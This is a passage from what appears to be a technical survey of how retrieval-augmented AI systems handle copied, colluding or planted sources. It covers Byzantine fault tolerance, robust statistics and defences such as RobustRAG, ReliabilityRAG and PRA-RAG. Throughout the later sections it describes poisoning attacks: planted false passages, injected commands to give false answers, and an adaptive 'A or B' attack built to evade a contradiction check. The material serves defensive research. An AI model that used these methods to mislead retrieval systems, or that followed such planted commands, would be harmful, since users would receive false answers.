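The strongest models' near-perfect results also depended on the prompt stating the accuracy of the reports and the correlation between them, which web pages don't do. In a later run on 998 of the problems, the researchers described the correlation only in words and left out some of the other figures. Opus then matched the correct probability in 319 cases and Sol in 435, whereas both had matched it in all 998 when given the full information.

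### Several papers from one clinical trial

Medicine is one of the few fields that keep a usable record of which study each paper's evidence comes from. One trial can lead to a main paper, a safety analysis and a long-term follow-up, and a registration number often connects them. The Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to systematic reviews, tells reviewers to link all reports of a study and keep the useful information from each. Reviewers who do this count the study only once.

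*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models do the same. In one example, the researchers gave a model the main report of STRIVE, a trial of the migraine drug erenumab. They first asked which of two other papers added an independent study: a later analysis of the same patients or a report on ARISE, a trial with different patients. In separate conversations, they supplied one of these two papers and asked the model to assess the combined evidence.

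GPT-5.5 could recognise when two papers reported the same trial if asked, but didn't take this into account when it weighed the evidence. It picked out the independent trial in all ten attempts for each of three drugs, yet it marked the second paper from the shared trial as independent corroboration in all five attempts for each drug. It handled literal repetition correctly in all 45 attempts.

Showing GPT-5.5 the trial identifiers and telling it to combine evidence by trial largely fixed this error. In two further cases, the error fell from four attempts in five to none, and the model still credited the independent trial every time. Small Qwen and Gemma models made the error in every attempt even with the instruction. The main comparison covers only a few medical topics, and repeating a question five times measures how stable the answer is rather than how common the error would be across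 medicine. The grouping instruction still has an advantage over a rule that keeps only the earliest report, because the model can read and use the later papers.

### What recorded provenance can prove

Most web pages have no equivalent of a trial registration number, but a system could build its own record of which documents an agent had read before writing a summary and which connections the agent had added itself. If this record shows that a page draws only on the gazetteer, and the gazetteer is already among the evidence, the page adds no further evidence.

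A complete record would also have to cover what the writer already knew. Bara points out that a language model asked only to paraphrase a report may correct or supplement it from memory. Memory can also cause double counting, because a model's prior belief in 1874 may go back to the same gazetteer as the retrieved pages.

Provenance can prove that two pages share a source, but not that they are independent. The gazetteer, the newspaper supplement and the leaflet look like three separate sources. If all of them relied on a lost brochure from the brewery, they count as one, and no surviving document would show it. An authentic record also doesn't establish that the original was right, since it can accurately trace a claim back to a misprint.

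A record may also be dishonest. Kawada and Kellis found that a claim about where evidence came from can change the weight a model gives that evidence, even when nothing in the conversation confirms the claim. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, a false note that copies were independent didn't significantly increase acceptance in any model. A note that cast doubt had more effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted all the lies when three reports used different words, but only 36% when a note called the reports rewrites of one story. Such a note would have the same effect on honest reports if the model believed it. The agency could therefore write on its own page that the other nine websites all copied a misprint, the same note the historian would truthfully write.

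Bara suggests that cryptography could help with part of this problem, because two sources might be able to prove that their evidence doesn't overlap without revealing it. A journalist could then show that two reports came from different informants while keeping both names secret. The proof would still depend on people recording their sources honestly at the start, and they have more reason to hide a shared origin when a system gives more weight to independent sources.

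### Sources that collude without copying

Suppose the agency pays three bloggers to claim that the brewery opened in 1847. One cites a family diary, another an old photograph and the third a conversation with a retired brewer, all invented. The bloggers never copy from one another, so their pages have different names, details and wording, and a search for copies finds nothing.

None of the methods in *Copies Are Not Confirmations* solved this. When two sources coordinated on a lie, phi4 accepted 62% of the lies when shown all the reports and 61% after suspected copies were removed. The rule that required two separate groups of reports accepted 99%. In Bara's terms, the three blogs do share a root, the agency's decision to spread the date, but no document records that decision.

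Honest sources that agree can look exactly like the agency's bloggers. Three people who separately examined a diary, a photograph and a brewer's memories would also publish pages with different details and the same date, so a filter strict enough to discard the bloggers' posts would discard these pages too. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* recommends signals from outside the articles, such as common ownership and the timing of publication. These might expose a careless campaign, but the agency could hide them by paying the bloggers privately and spreading their posts over several months. The system would then have to check whether the diary, the photograph and the brewer exist.

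## What fault tolerance and robust statistics guarantee

Reliability weights require a track record for each source, and counting roots requires a history for each page. Computer scientists and statisticians have proved theorems that require neither. The theorems assume a maximum number of faulty participants and bound the damage those participants can do, however closely they collude. This guarantee covers the agency's three bloggers if the assumed maximum is at least three.

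### The Byzantine generals

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, imagine an army camped around an enemy city. Its generals communicate only by messenger, and some may be traitors. One of them, the commander, sends the others, the lieutenants, an order to attack or retreat. A solution has to meet two conditions:

- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the commander's order.

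The generals stand for the parts of a computer system, and a traitor is a part with a Byzantine fault, which means it may behave in any way, including sending different information to different parts of the system.

Three generals can't coordinate reliably if even one is a traitor. Suppose the commander orders Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander's order was to retreat. If Lieutenant 2 is lying, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 has to attack. But the commander may instead be the traitor and have sent the lieutenants different orders. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so has to attack in both. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 has to obey an order to retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack while the other retreats.

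The result extends to larger armies. Suppose a method let 3f generals cope with f traitors. Three generals could then use it by each playing the parts of f generals. A single traitor among the three would control only f parts, so the method would solve the three-general problem, which is impossible. Agreement therefore requires

n ≥ 3f + 1

Four generals are enough for one traitor. Each lieutenant forwards the commander's order to the other two, then follows the majority of the three reports in hand. If one lieutenant lies about a loyal commander's order, each loyal lieutenant still has two true reports and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and end up with the same three reports, so they make the same decision. (They retreat if there is no majority.)

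Unforgeable signatures make the problem easier. A lieutenant can no longer misreport the commander's order, and two conflicting orders with the commander's signature expose the commander as a traitor. Lamport and colleagues prove that loyal generals can then agree despite any number of traitors. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers (Pease, Shostak and Lamport), gives 2f + 1 generals as enough to tolerate f traitors with signatures. A majority vote on the generals' own opinions needs the same number.

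### One reader and ten reports

A RAG system that reads ten pages has an easier task than the lieutenants, because no other reader has to reach the same conclusion. (If several agents fetch the pages separately, the harder problem can return, since a website can send different text to different visitors.)

Suppose f of the n reports are lies and all the others are true. The true answer then has n − f votes and any lie has at most f, so a majority vote is right if n − f is greater than f. That requires

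n ≥ 2f + 1

A majority vote among ten pages gives the right answer even if four of them are wrong, whereas ten generals exchanging unsigned messages can tolerate only three traitors. No rule that uses only the pages' claims can tolerate five wrong pages, because if five gave 1847 and five gave 1874, either group could be wrong.

### Honest sources with the wrong value

This proof assumes that every honest report is true. Lamport and colleagues discuss the corresponding assumption for real computers. A majority vote among processors works if all the sound ones start from the same input and so produce the same output. But if that input comes from a broken radar, they will agree on a meaningless value, so Lamport and colleagues recommend several radars for important inputs. The nine brewery websites resemble nine sound processors connected to one broken radar.

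Work on distributed optimisation, in which many machines jointly search for the solution with the lowest total loss, makes the assumption precise. *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (2021) states that a system of n machines, up to f of them faulty, can recover the honest machines' exact solution if and only if the honest machines have "2f-redundancy". This means that any n − 2f honest machines would reach the same solution as all the honest machines together. With ten machines and one fault, any eight honest machines must reach the same solution as all nine. *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (2021) credits the idea to Gupta and Vaidya.

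The nine copied pages meet this condition perfectly, since any eight of them give 1874. The system is therefore guaranteed to return 1874, and it treats the historian as the fault. A broader definition of a fault doesn't help. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) counts honest but mistaken agents as Byzantine, along with attackers. By that definition nine of the ten websites are faulty, which is far beyond the limit, so there is no guarantee.

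Language models can also make the same mistakes as one another. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) combined repeated model answers by polling and found no consistent gain in accuracy across five benchmarks, even with 25 times the compute of a single answer. Polling should have helped if the answers had been better than chance and their errors independent, so the models probably repeated many of the same mistakes.

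### The swap argument

Every rule that uses only the sources' claims faces a conflict between resisting liars and accepting corrections. Suppose such a rule always returns the truth when at most f of n sources lie and the rest are right, with f below half of n. If f sources dissent and all the others agree with each other, the rule must return the majority's claim, because the dissenters could be the f liars. It returns the same claim even when the dissenters are right.

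A rule that always resists f liars must return the majority's answer when f dissenters are lying. If the dissenters are instead truthful and the majority is mistaken, the claims are exactly the same, so the rule must return the same answer, which is now wrong. Such a rule therefore always rejects f truthful dissenters as well.

In the brewery example, n is 10 and f is 1. A rule that resists a single liar on any page has to return 1874 whenever nine pages give 1874 and one gives 1847, so a lone correction fails whichever page it is on. The operator could make an exception for one website, such as the county archive's, and follow it even when it stands alone. But the rule would then no longer resist a lie on that website, and the exception would rest on a judgement about the archive that doesn't come from the ten claims.

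The same trade-off applies to larger minorities. A rule that resists up to four liars among ten sources also rejects up to four truthful dissenters. An operator could instead let a minority win once it has two sources. This rule would stop a single liar and accept a correction backed by two sources, but it would also let two liars control the answer.

More sources don't remove the problem. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2023) describes a 2017 result by Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky about people who report how likely they think an event is. Even infinitely many reports may not reveal the truth without very strong assumptions about the evidence behind them. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) describes a similar problem with people who rate items for quality. If fewer than half the raters are reliable, an attacker can create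 others who behave just like the reliable ones but with the items shuffled, so only ratings from outside the group can show which raters to believe.

To break the symmetry, a system needs information that makes one of the two cases more likely than the other:

- The share of lone dissenters who turn out to be right on similar questions. This gives the odds, though they are the same for the historian and the agency.
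- Each source's accuracy on questions whose answers somebody has established independently.
- The evidence roots of the pages. If there are only two, they are too few to outvote even one liar.
- Proof that an attacker doesn't control a particular source. A valid signature from the county archive would rule out the agency as the author, though not a mistake by the archive.
- What honest sources expect other sources to say.
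- A check of the disputed claim against evidence outside the ten pages.

The use of expectations comes from Prelec, Seung and McCoy, who asked people to predict other people's answers as well as give their own. Their method chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Suppose the nine websites expect nobody to give 1847, while the historian correctly expects one page in ten to do so. The average prediction for 1847 is then 1%, but its actual share is 10%, so the method chooses 1847. This could help the historian if everyone is honest, but the agency could make the same prediction, and the method would then choose its false date.

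### Mean, median and breakdown point

Robust statistics deals with numerical data in which some values may be wildly wrong. *The Breakdown Point* (Davies and Gather, 2007) defines an estimate's finite-sample breakdown point as the smallest share of the data whose replacement can push the estimate arbitrarily far away.

Suppose ten pages say how many barrels the brewery sold in its first year: 470, 480, 490, 495, 500, 500, 505, 510, 520 and 530. The mean is 500. The median, halfway between the two middle values, is also 500. So is a trimmed mean that leaves out the lowest and highest values and averages the other eight. The agency now replaces the highest figures, one after another, with 50,000:

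| Planted figures | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 1 | 5,447 | 500 | 500 |
| 2 | 10,395 | 6,685 | 500 |
| 4 | 20,294 | 19,058 | 500 |
| 5 | 25,244 | 25,246 | 25,250 |

One planted figure is enough to ruin the mean. The trimmed mean survives one but not two, because it removes only one value from the top. The median survives four. For these ten values, the breakdown points are therefore 10% for the mean, 20% for the trimmed mean and 50% for the median. As samples grow, the mean's breakdown point falls towards zero, since one bad value is always enough, while the median's stays at about half. (*Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003), a set of lecture notes, instead counts the largest share an estimate can survive, so its figures are one data point lower.)

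An attacker can still move the median a little. If the agency had replaced the four lowest figures instead of the four highest, the median would have risen to 525. But *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) points out that if fewer than half the values are corrupted, the median always lies within the range of the honest ones.

The lecture notes prove that no estimate can have a higher breakdown point than the median if it shifts with the data, meaning that adding 1,000 to every value adds 1,000 to the estimate. The proof adds a million to five of the ten original figures. The result could be the original sample with five figures raised, or a sample a million higher with five figures lowered. An estimate that survived five corrupted values would have to stay near both 500 and 1,000,500. An estimate that does not shift with the data can avoid breaking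 down entirely, such as one that always returns 500, but that estimate is useless.

Robust statistics also discount an outlier that is correct. If the gazetteer had dropped a zero from 5,000 and nine websites had copied the result, the median would still be 500, no matter how good the historian's evidence for 5,000 was.

### Krum and the geometric median

Many problems involve long lists of numbers, or vectors, instead of single values. When several machines train a model together, each one proposes a vector of changes to the model's parameters, and a central server usually averages the proposals. Blanchard and colleagues prove that one Byzantine machine can then dictate the result. If there are ten machines and the attacker wants the average to be U, it proposes

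V₁₀ = 10U − (V₁ + V₂ + … + V₉)

The other nine proposals cancel out. A different set of fixed weights would not help, as long as the attacker's weight isn't zero.

The server could instead choose the proposal with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. This works against one attacker but not two. The first attacker proposes a vector so extreme that it moves the average of all the proposals far from the honest ones, and the second proposes that average. The average is the point with the smallest total squared distance to the proposals, so the server selects the second attacker's vector.

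Blanchard and colleagues designed Krum to prevent this by ignoring distant proposals. For each of the n vectors, the server adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 closest others, where f is the number of attackers allowed for, and selects the vector with the lowest total. If the proposals are the single numbers 498, 500, 501, 504 and 50,000, and f is 1, each score uses the two closest neighbours. The score for 500 is 1² + 2² = 5, compared with 10 for 501, 13 for 498, 25 for 504 and about 4.9 billion for 50,000, so Krum returns 500.

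Krum's guarantee requires more than 2f + 2 machines when f of them are attackers, so a group of ten can include at most three attackers. It also assumes that the honest machines' estimates are independent, right on average, and not too variable. Nine machines with the same biased data would break the assumption that estimates are independent and right on average, as would nine websites with the same misprint.

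The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the data points. Because the distances aren't squared, every point pulls on the answer with the same strength, however far away it is, so an attacker gains no extra influence by proposing something more extreme. Davies and Gather show that this estimate reaches the maximum breakdown point of one half. They also note the drawback that the answer can depend on the units. Measuring one quantity in metres and another in kilometres may give a different result from using metres for both.

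How close can such methods get to the average of the honest vectors? Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, measure this with a robustness coefficient, κ*. It is the largest possible value, over all data and every possible set of honest participants, of

(squared distance from the output to the honest average) / (variance of the honest vectors)

They prove that no rule can have a finite κ* unless n is greater than 2f, and that κ* is always at least

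f / (n − 2f)

With ten vectors, this minimum is 0.125 for one attacker, 0.75 for three and 2 for four. For one attacker, their bounds put Krum's κ* between 0.8 and about 6.6. MultiKrum, which averages several of the best-scoring vectors, does better, with a κ* between 0.5 and about 2.6 when it averages nine of the ten.

The coefficient measures the error relative to the disagreement among honest participants, because an attacker can hide within that disagreement. Bareilles and colleagues say that if all the honest vectors are identical, any reasonable rule should return their common value. But again, this does not show whether the common value is true.

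### A short list instead of one answer

None of these methods can guarantee a good answer when half or more of the data is bad. In *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016), Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant studied what is possible when only a share α of the data is sound and the rest may be anything. If half the data is real and the other half is a copy of it shifted by a large amount, nobody can tell which half is real, but an algorithm can return both possible answers.

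A problem is list-decodable if an algorithm can return a short list that contains at least one accurate answer. This is often possible because bad data that resembles the sound data can't shift the answer far. Bad data that looks very different forms a separate group, which the algorithm can represent with a separate answer on the list.

The length of the list depends on α, the share of the data that is sound. At most 1/α separate groups can be that large, so if α is 10% there are at most ten, and any of them could be the sound one. *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians* (2017) explains that the list must cover every plausible group, so an algorithm can't shorten it by dropping the groups that look least likely. It can still remove near-duplicates. *List-Decodable Mean Estimation via Iterative Multi-Filtering* (2020) does this by keeping a candidate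 only if it is far enough from those already on the list, which leaves at most 2/α candidates.

For numerical data, even the best answer on the list may be imprecise. Charikar and colleagues bound its error, apart from logarithmic factors, by a multiple of σ/√α, where σ measures the spread of the sound data and α is the share of the data that is sound. Cutting α from 40% to 10% therefore doubles the bound. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) notes that the error often has to grow without limit as α approaches zero.

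A longer list can reduce the error, but at a high price. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, prove that for normally distributed data with a known spread, an error of at most ε requires a list whose length is roughly

exp(log²(1/α) / ε²)

apart from a constant in the exponent. Halving the permitted error makes the exponent four times as large.

### Choosing from the list

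A small amount of trusted data can then identify the right answer. Charikar and colleagues call this semi-verified learning and expect the number of verified data points needed to choose among m candidates to be proportional to log(m). The number grows slowly because one well-chosen check can eliminate many candidates. If each check eliminated half of the remaining candidates, ten candidates would need about four checks and a thousand would need about ten.

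Steinhardt and colleagues apply the idea to human ratings, which resemble claims on web pages more than vectors do. Only a share α of the raters is reliable, and the others may collude. Reliable raters roughly agree with one another, so they should form one large group. At most 1/α groups can be that large. The person running the project rates a few randomly chosen items and keeps the group that agrees best with those ratings. The number of items they must rate doesn't grow with the size of the dataset.

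*A Data Prism* (2017) proves a similar result for true-or-false statements. Each worker judges some of the statements, only a small share of the workers are reliable, and the number of statements that somebody must verify does not depend on how many statements there are.

List decoding can correct the result in the earlier example of 100 questions, where cross-checking rated a perfect historian below nine websites that had copied a gazetteer. It would put both sets of answers on its list, since a 10% share is enough to qualify. Somebody could then look up the answer to any of the 40 questions on which the two sets disagree, and a single check would favour the historian. In practice good sources also make mistakes, so it would take several checks.

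Like reliability weights, the method would fail against an agency that earns trust before it lies, unless somebody checks the false date itself.

### From numbers to text

The limit of n ≥ 2f + 1 applies to written claims as well as numbers, but only if each page has one vote, which isn't the case when the model reads the pages together in a shared context. RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG restore a limit by having the model answer from passages separately and then combining the results.

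Averaging can produce an answer that no source gives. For example, the mean of nine reports of 1874 and one of 1847 is about 1871. A median avoids this problem for dates, but it can't be used for place names or the causes of a fire, which have no natural order. The breakdown point also loses its usual meaning when there are only two possible answers, because an estimate can't move arbitrarily far. The relevant measure is then the number of votes an attacker needs to change the winner.

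Krum and the geometric median also assume that similar claims are close together and different ones far apart. Software can turn sentences into vectors, but "The brewery opened in 1847" and "The brewery opened in 1874" are likely to end up very close, while a long paragraph and a short note that both give 1874 may be far apart. A rule based on these distances would partly measure style. Extracting each page's answer and then grouping identical answers would be safer, although that step can also introduce errors.

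List-decoding is easier to adapt because it needs only separate groups and an estimate of α. In the brewery example, the list has two entries, 1847 and 1874, and both are exact, so the trade-off between accuracy and length disappears. But list-decoding assumes that at least a share α of the pages is right. If the brewery opened in 1851 and none of the ten pages gives that date, the list doesn't contain the correct date.

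The final check also has to be reliable. Charikar and colleagues assume that the verified data is certain to be sound. Looking for the licence at the archive could meet that standard. Checking the date on another website that used the gazetteer would only add an eleventh unverified report.

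## Answering from each passage separately and then combining

Several defences have the model answer from each page separately. The tenth brewery page can still call 1874 "a common error", but this no longer affects how the model reads the other nine. Software then combines the answers, and the method it uses determines how much a single page can change the final answer.

### RobustRAG: counting keywords

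Xiang and colleagues first posted their defence, RobustRAG, in 2024. Its simpler version has five steps:

1. Divide the retrieved passages into groups. By default, each passage is a group of its own.
2. Have the model answer the question from one group at a time, or reply "I don't know" if the group contains nothing relevant.
3. Extract the keywords from each answer, and count how many answers contain each keyword.
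4. Drop every keyword whose count is below a threshold.
5. Have the model answer the question again from the remaining keywords, without any of the passages.

The method counts keywords because a vote on whole answers would treat "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" as different answers. Each answer adds at most one to a keyword's count, so repeating "1847" fifty times on a planted page has no more effect on the count than stating it once.

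For short questions, the default threshold is

μ = min(0.2 · n, 3)

where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know". All ten brewery pages give a date, so n is 10 and the threshold is 2. The keyword "1874" has a count of nine and stays. The keyword "1847" has a count of one and goes, whether the historian or the advertising agency wrote the page. The page's reference to a licence in the county archive disappears too, so the model never considers it when it writes the final answer.

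This threshold is much lower than a majority. If two of the ten pages gave 1847, both dates would survive. The final prompt lists the keywords alphabetically without their counts, so it would not show that eight pages supported one date and two the other. The model would probably rely on its memory. If five or fewer passages produce an answer, the threshold is one or less, so even a keyword from a single page survives.

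### Adding up next-token probabilities

The second version of RobustRAG combines the passages while the model is writing. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. RobustRAG computes these probabilities separately for each passage, adds them up, and picks the token with the highest total. It appends this token to the answer and repeats this for the next one.

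Suppose, for simplicity, that a year is a single token. From each of the nine pages, the model gives 1874 a probability of 0.8 and 1847 a probability of 0.1. From the tenth page, it gives 1847 a probability of 1. The totals are 7.2 for 1874 and 1.9 for 1847. A probability can't exceed 1, so the tenth page can't add any more to the total for 1847.

For longer texts, Xiang and colleagues add a rule for when the two leading tokens are within a set margin of each other. The model then uses the token it would have written without any documents. A planted page can't influence that token, and many words in a biography can be predicted from grammar without the documents. The rule wouldn't help the historian if the model has learned the misprint.

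Larger groups of passages make the separate answers better informed but give a planted page more influence. With Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, the token version lost seven percentage points of accuracy on one question set with no attack. Groups of three passages removed that loss, but ten passages then make only four groups, so one planted page affects a quarter of them.

### What a certificate proves

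Tests against known attacks can't rule out a better attack, so Xiang and colleagues calculate the worst answer an attacker could cause by planting k′ passages with any content.

The calculation is simplest for a plain vote on a multiple-choice question. Suppose an attacker plants one passage among ten. It pushes the lowest-ranked honest passage off the list, which leaves nine honest votes. If these split six to three, the winner leads by three and the planted vote can't change the result. If they split five to four, the planted vote creates a tie. The winner is therefore safe if

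votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > k′

Certified accuracy is the share of questions for which the answer is both safe and correct. Researchers need the honest passages and the correct answer to calculate it. They can therefore certify results on a test set, but an operator can't certify the answer to a live question.

The same idea works for keywords. Suppose nine honest passages all produce an answer and the attacker adds a tenth, so the threshold is 2. Keywords that appear in two or more honest answers always survive, while those that appear in none, including any the attacker invents, are always dropped. The attacker can only decide whether keywords that appear in exactly one honest answer survive. Software tries every combination of these, has the model answer from each, and records the worst result. If there are more than 15 such keywords, it counts the question as uncertified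 instead.

On 100 questions about current events from RealtimeQA, Mistral-7B with RobustRAG's keyword version got 71% right when there was no attack. Xiang and colleagues certified 38% accuracy against one planted passage among ten. Ordinary RAG got 69% right without an attack and had no certified accuracy. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, a plain vote got 81% right without an attack and had 71% certified accuracy, which suggests that free-text answers account for much of the keyword version's gap between accuracy without an attack and certified accuracy.

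The certified figure is a lower bound on accuracy, and actual attacks did less damage than it allows for. With a PoisonedRAG text planted, the keyword version still got 72% right, and the false answer appeared in 15% of cases, compared with 80% for ordinary RAG. Certified accuracy necessarily fell to zero when half the passages were planted.

A certificate doesn't rule out honest mistakes. In the second version of the brewery story, 1874 is wrong but leads by nine votes to one, so another planted page couldn't change the result.

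### ReliabilityRAG: the largest set that agrees

Reducing passages to keywords loses information, especially when the answer should be long. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses the separate answers only to select documents, which the model then reads together and in full.

The method first gets an answer from each document and discards documents that lead to "I don't know". A classifier trained to recognise contradictions then compares every pair of answers. If the classifier gives a contradiction a probability of at least 0.5, the method draws a line between the two documents in a contradiction graph. It then looks for the largest set of documents with no lines between them, called a maximum independent set. With twenty documents, a computer can check all of the roughly one million subsets in milliseconds.

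The method uses search rank only to break ties between equally large sets. If documents 1, 2 and 3 form one such set and documents 1, 2 and 5 form another, the method picks the first, because document 3 ranks above document 5.

In the brewery example, lines connect the historian's page to each of the other nine, and no lines connect those nine to each other. The nine pages form the largest set, so the model reads only them and answers 1874. Search rank matters only in a tie, so the historian's page would be left out even if it were the top result.

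Shen and colleagues prove that the selected set is very likely to contain no planted documents if the list is long enough, an attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents, and the classifier's error rates are low. For twenty documents of which four are planted, one version of the error-rate condition is that the classifier reports a false contradiction in fewer than 1.6% of pairs of honest documents and misses fewer than about 25% of contradictions between honest and planted documents. The proof also assumes that these errors are independent.

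For shorter lists, Shen and colleagues simulated thousands of random graphs with a 5% rate of false contradictions. Planted documents almost never entered the largest set until about three of ten documents, or seven of twenty, were planted. With a perfect classifier, the method works as long as fewer than half the documents are planted.

The proof assumes that honest documents never contradict each other, so it counts any contradiction between them as the classifier's mistake. In the second version of the brewery story, all ten pages are honest, yet nine of their 45 pairs contradict each other. A classifier that correctly recognises these contradictions therefore violates the theorem's condition.

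In the main experiments, the researchers replaced one of ten documents with either a false account or a command to give a false answer. These are the accuracies of GPT-4o-mini on the 100 RealtimeQA questions:

| System | No attack | False account at rank 1 | False account at rank 10 | Command at rank 1 | Command at rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 77% | 45% | 55% | 49% | 64% |
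| RobustRAG (keywords) | 71% | 67% | 68% | 68% | 70% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% | 70% | 76% |

ReliabilityRAG recovers most of the lost accuracy in every column and loses almost none when there is no attack. With the attack at rank 1, it answers only two or three more questions correctly than RobustRAG. An attack at rank 1 also removes the most relevant honest document, so some loss of accuracy there is probably unavoidable.

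The advantage is clearer for biographies, which another model scored out of 100. Without an attack, ordinary RAG scored 81.0, ReliabilityRAG 80.1 and RobustRAG 61.2. When an attacker planted a command in the top-ranked passage, ReliabilityRAG scored 77.9 and RobustRAG 60.4.

### Sampling from a long list

Checking every subset becomes impractical for hundreds of documents, so Shen and colleagues also propose weighted sampling. In their experiments, they draw 20 samples of two documents each from a ranked list of 50, with each document 0.9 times as likely to be drawn as the one ranked above it. The model answers from each sample, and the contradiction graph then compares the samples instead of single documents.

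These weights strongly favour the top of the list. The first document has about a 10% chance in each draw, and the fiftieth has less than 0.06%. Over all 40 draws, the fiftieth has about a 2% chance of being drawn at least once. A planted page that far down is therefore nearly harmless, but the model will also almost never read a correction there.

GPT-4o-mini got 76% of RealtimeQA questions right using this method when a false account was at rank 50, compared with 61% using ordinary RAG. When the false account was at rank 1, it got 64% right using this method and 45% using ordinary RAG. In a separate test with Mistral-7B, a planted command got into the final selection for 61.4% of questions at rank 1, compared with 0.8% at rank 50. The rank 1 figure is high partly because the "I don't know" filter often leaves few documents to oppose the planted one.

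### PRA-RAG: choosing a typical group of passages

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the passages directly, without generating a separate answer from each. It uses embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a model computes to represent a text's meaning.

By default, the system retrieves eight passages and forms all 56 possible groups of three. It joins the three embeddings in each group into one long vector and measures the angles between these vectors. It then picks the most typical group, which is the one with more than half of all the groups within the smallest angle of it. The system averages that group's three embeddings, giving more weight to passages that resemble the question, and the model answers once from that average.

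The method relies on most groups containing no planted passage. With K passages, ε of them planted, and groups of size n, the condition is

C(K − ε, n) > ½ · C(K, n)

where C(K, n) is the number of ways to choose n passages from K. For the ten brewery pages and groups of three, 84 of the 120 groups leave out the tenth page, so the condition holds. If two pages gave 1847, only 56 groups would leave out both, and the guarantee would lapse. A plain vote among ten can tolerate four planted pages. Tan and colleagues' method can do better than its guarantee, though. In a test with 20 passages, four of them planted, just under half of the groups of three were clean, yet the attack succeeded in at most 1% to 2% of cases.

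PRA-RAG's certificate is also weaker than RobustRAG's. It limits how far the averaged embedding can move but doesn't guarantee that the answer stays correct. For GPT-5-mini, the average limit was between 0.91 and 1.24 radians, or about 52 to 71 degrees, which leaves room for a substantial change in meaning. Sentences giving 1847 and 1874 probably have such similar embeddings that the date could change well within the limit.

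The paper is not entirely consistent about whether its method needs planted and honest passages to be clearly separate in the embedding space. It says in its description of the attacker that they don't have to be, but in an appendix it assumes a gap between them and says that no method based on embedding distances could guarantee a clean selection without one. The brewery pages may well have no such gap.

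In tests with eight passages, one of them planted, PRA-RAG stopped more attacks than RobustRAG but didn't always give more correct answers. These are the results for PoisonedRAG texts, with accuracy first and the attack's success rate second:

| Model and defence | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, RobustRAG | 66% / 9% | 66% / 12% | 56% / 24% |
| Mistral-7B, PRA-RAG | 62% / 1% | 63% / 1% | 37% / 3% |
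| Vicuna-7B, RobustRAG | 40% / 8% | 40% / 7% | 31% / 10% |
| Vicuna-7B, PRA-RAG | 49% / 1% | 68% / 1% | 49% / 0% |

PRA-RAG was also faster in these tests because the model writes only one answer. It took about 6 seconds per question on Natural Questions, compared with 27 for RobustRAG. Xiang and colleagues measured under 2 seconds for RobustRAG on their own hardware, so the ratio may depend heavily on the implementation.

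### Tests by other researchers and adaptive attacks

Independent tests of RobustRAG are less favourable than the original ones. In *ShieldRAG*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared several defences on 100 questions from each of three sets, with five retrieved documents per question. Without any attack, RobustRAG lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 82% to 71% on Natural Questions, from 91% to 80% on MS MARCO and from 81% to 43% on HotpotQA. Accuracy fell most on HotpotQA because its questions require combining facts from different documents, which a model that reads one document at a time can't do. Xiang and colleagues mention this limitation and suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones.

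With one planted document per question, RobustRAG cut the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 22% to 15% for Llama-3.1-8B, but it also cut the share of correct answers from 61% to 50%. With five planted documents, RobustRAG answered 29% of questions correctly and ordinary RAG answered 30%, which is unsurprising because the planted documents could then fill the whole list of retrieved documents.

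Zhao and colleagues tested a defence modelled on RobustRAG against five attacks that each plant a single document, again with five documents per question. The defence cut the success rate of their own attack, which presents a falsehood as an update to the record, from 82% to 43% on Natural Questions. Across three question sets, the five attacks still succeeded between 12% and 48% of the time. They did not measure how the defence affected accuracy without an attack.

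One planted document among five often succeeds against a method that limits each document's influence, probably because many of the honest documents contain no answer. Shen and colleagues found the correct answer word for word in only 26% of the search results for an average RealtimeQA question, and in 19% to 31% across their three question sets. If four honest documents lead to "I don't know", the planted document supplies the only answer. RobustRAG's default keyword threshold adds to the problem. It is never above one with five documents, so if these tests used the default, they removed no keywords.

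An adaptive attack is designed with the defence in mind. RobustRAG's certificate covers every such attack within its limit on planted passages, so the 38% holds for all of them. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) tested RobustRAG outside that limit, using planted passages reworded to evade the paper's own defence, RAGDefender. It reports that they succeeded against RobustRAG in 73% to 80% of cases. Rates that high suggest that planted passages made up a large share of the context, since a single one among ten had far less effect in the original tests.

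Shen and colleagues designed an attack against their own contradiction check. The planted document contains an instruction to answer "A or B", where A is correct and B is false. The classifier rarely detects a contradiction between "A or B" and "A". At rank 1, the attack raised the share of questions where the planted document entered the final selection from 61.4% to 72.4%. But accuracy didn't fall, because a model that reads "1874 or 1847" alongside several pages that give only 1874 tends to choose 1874.

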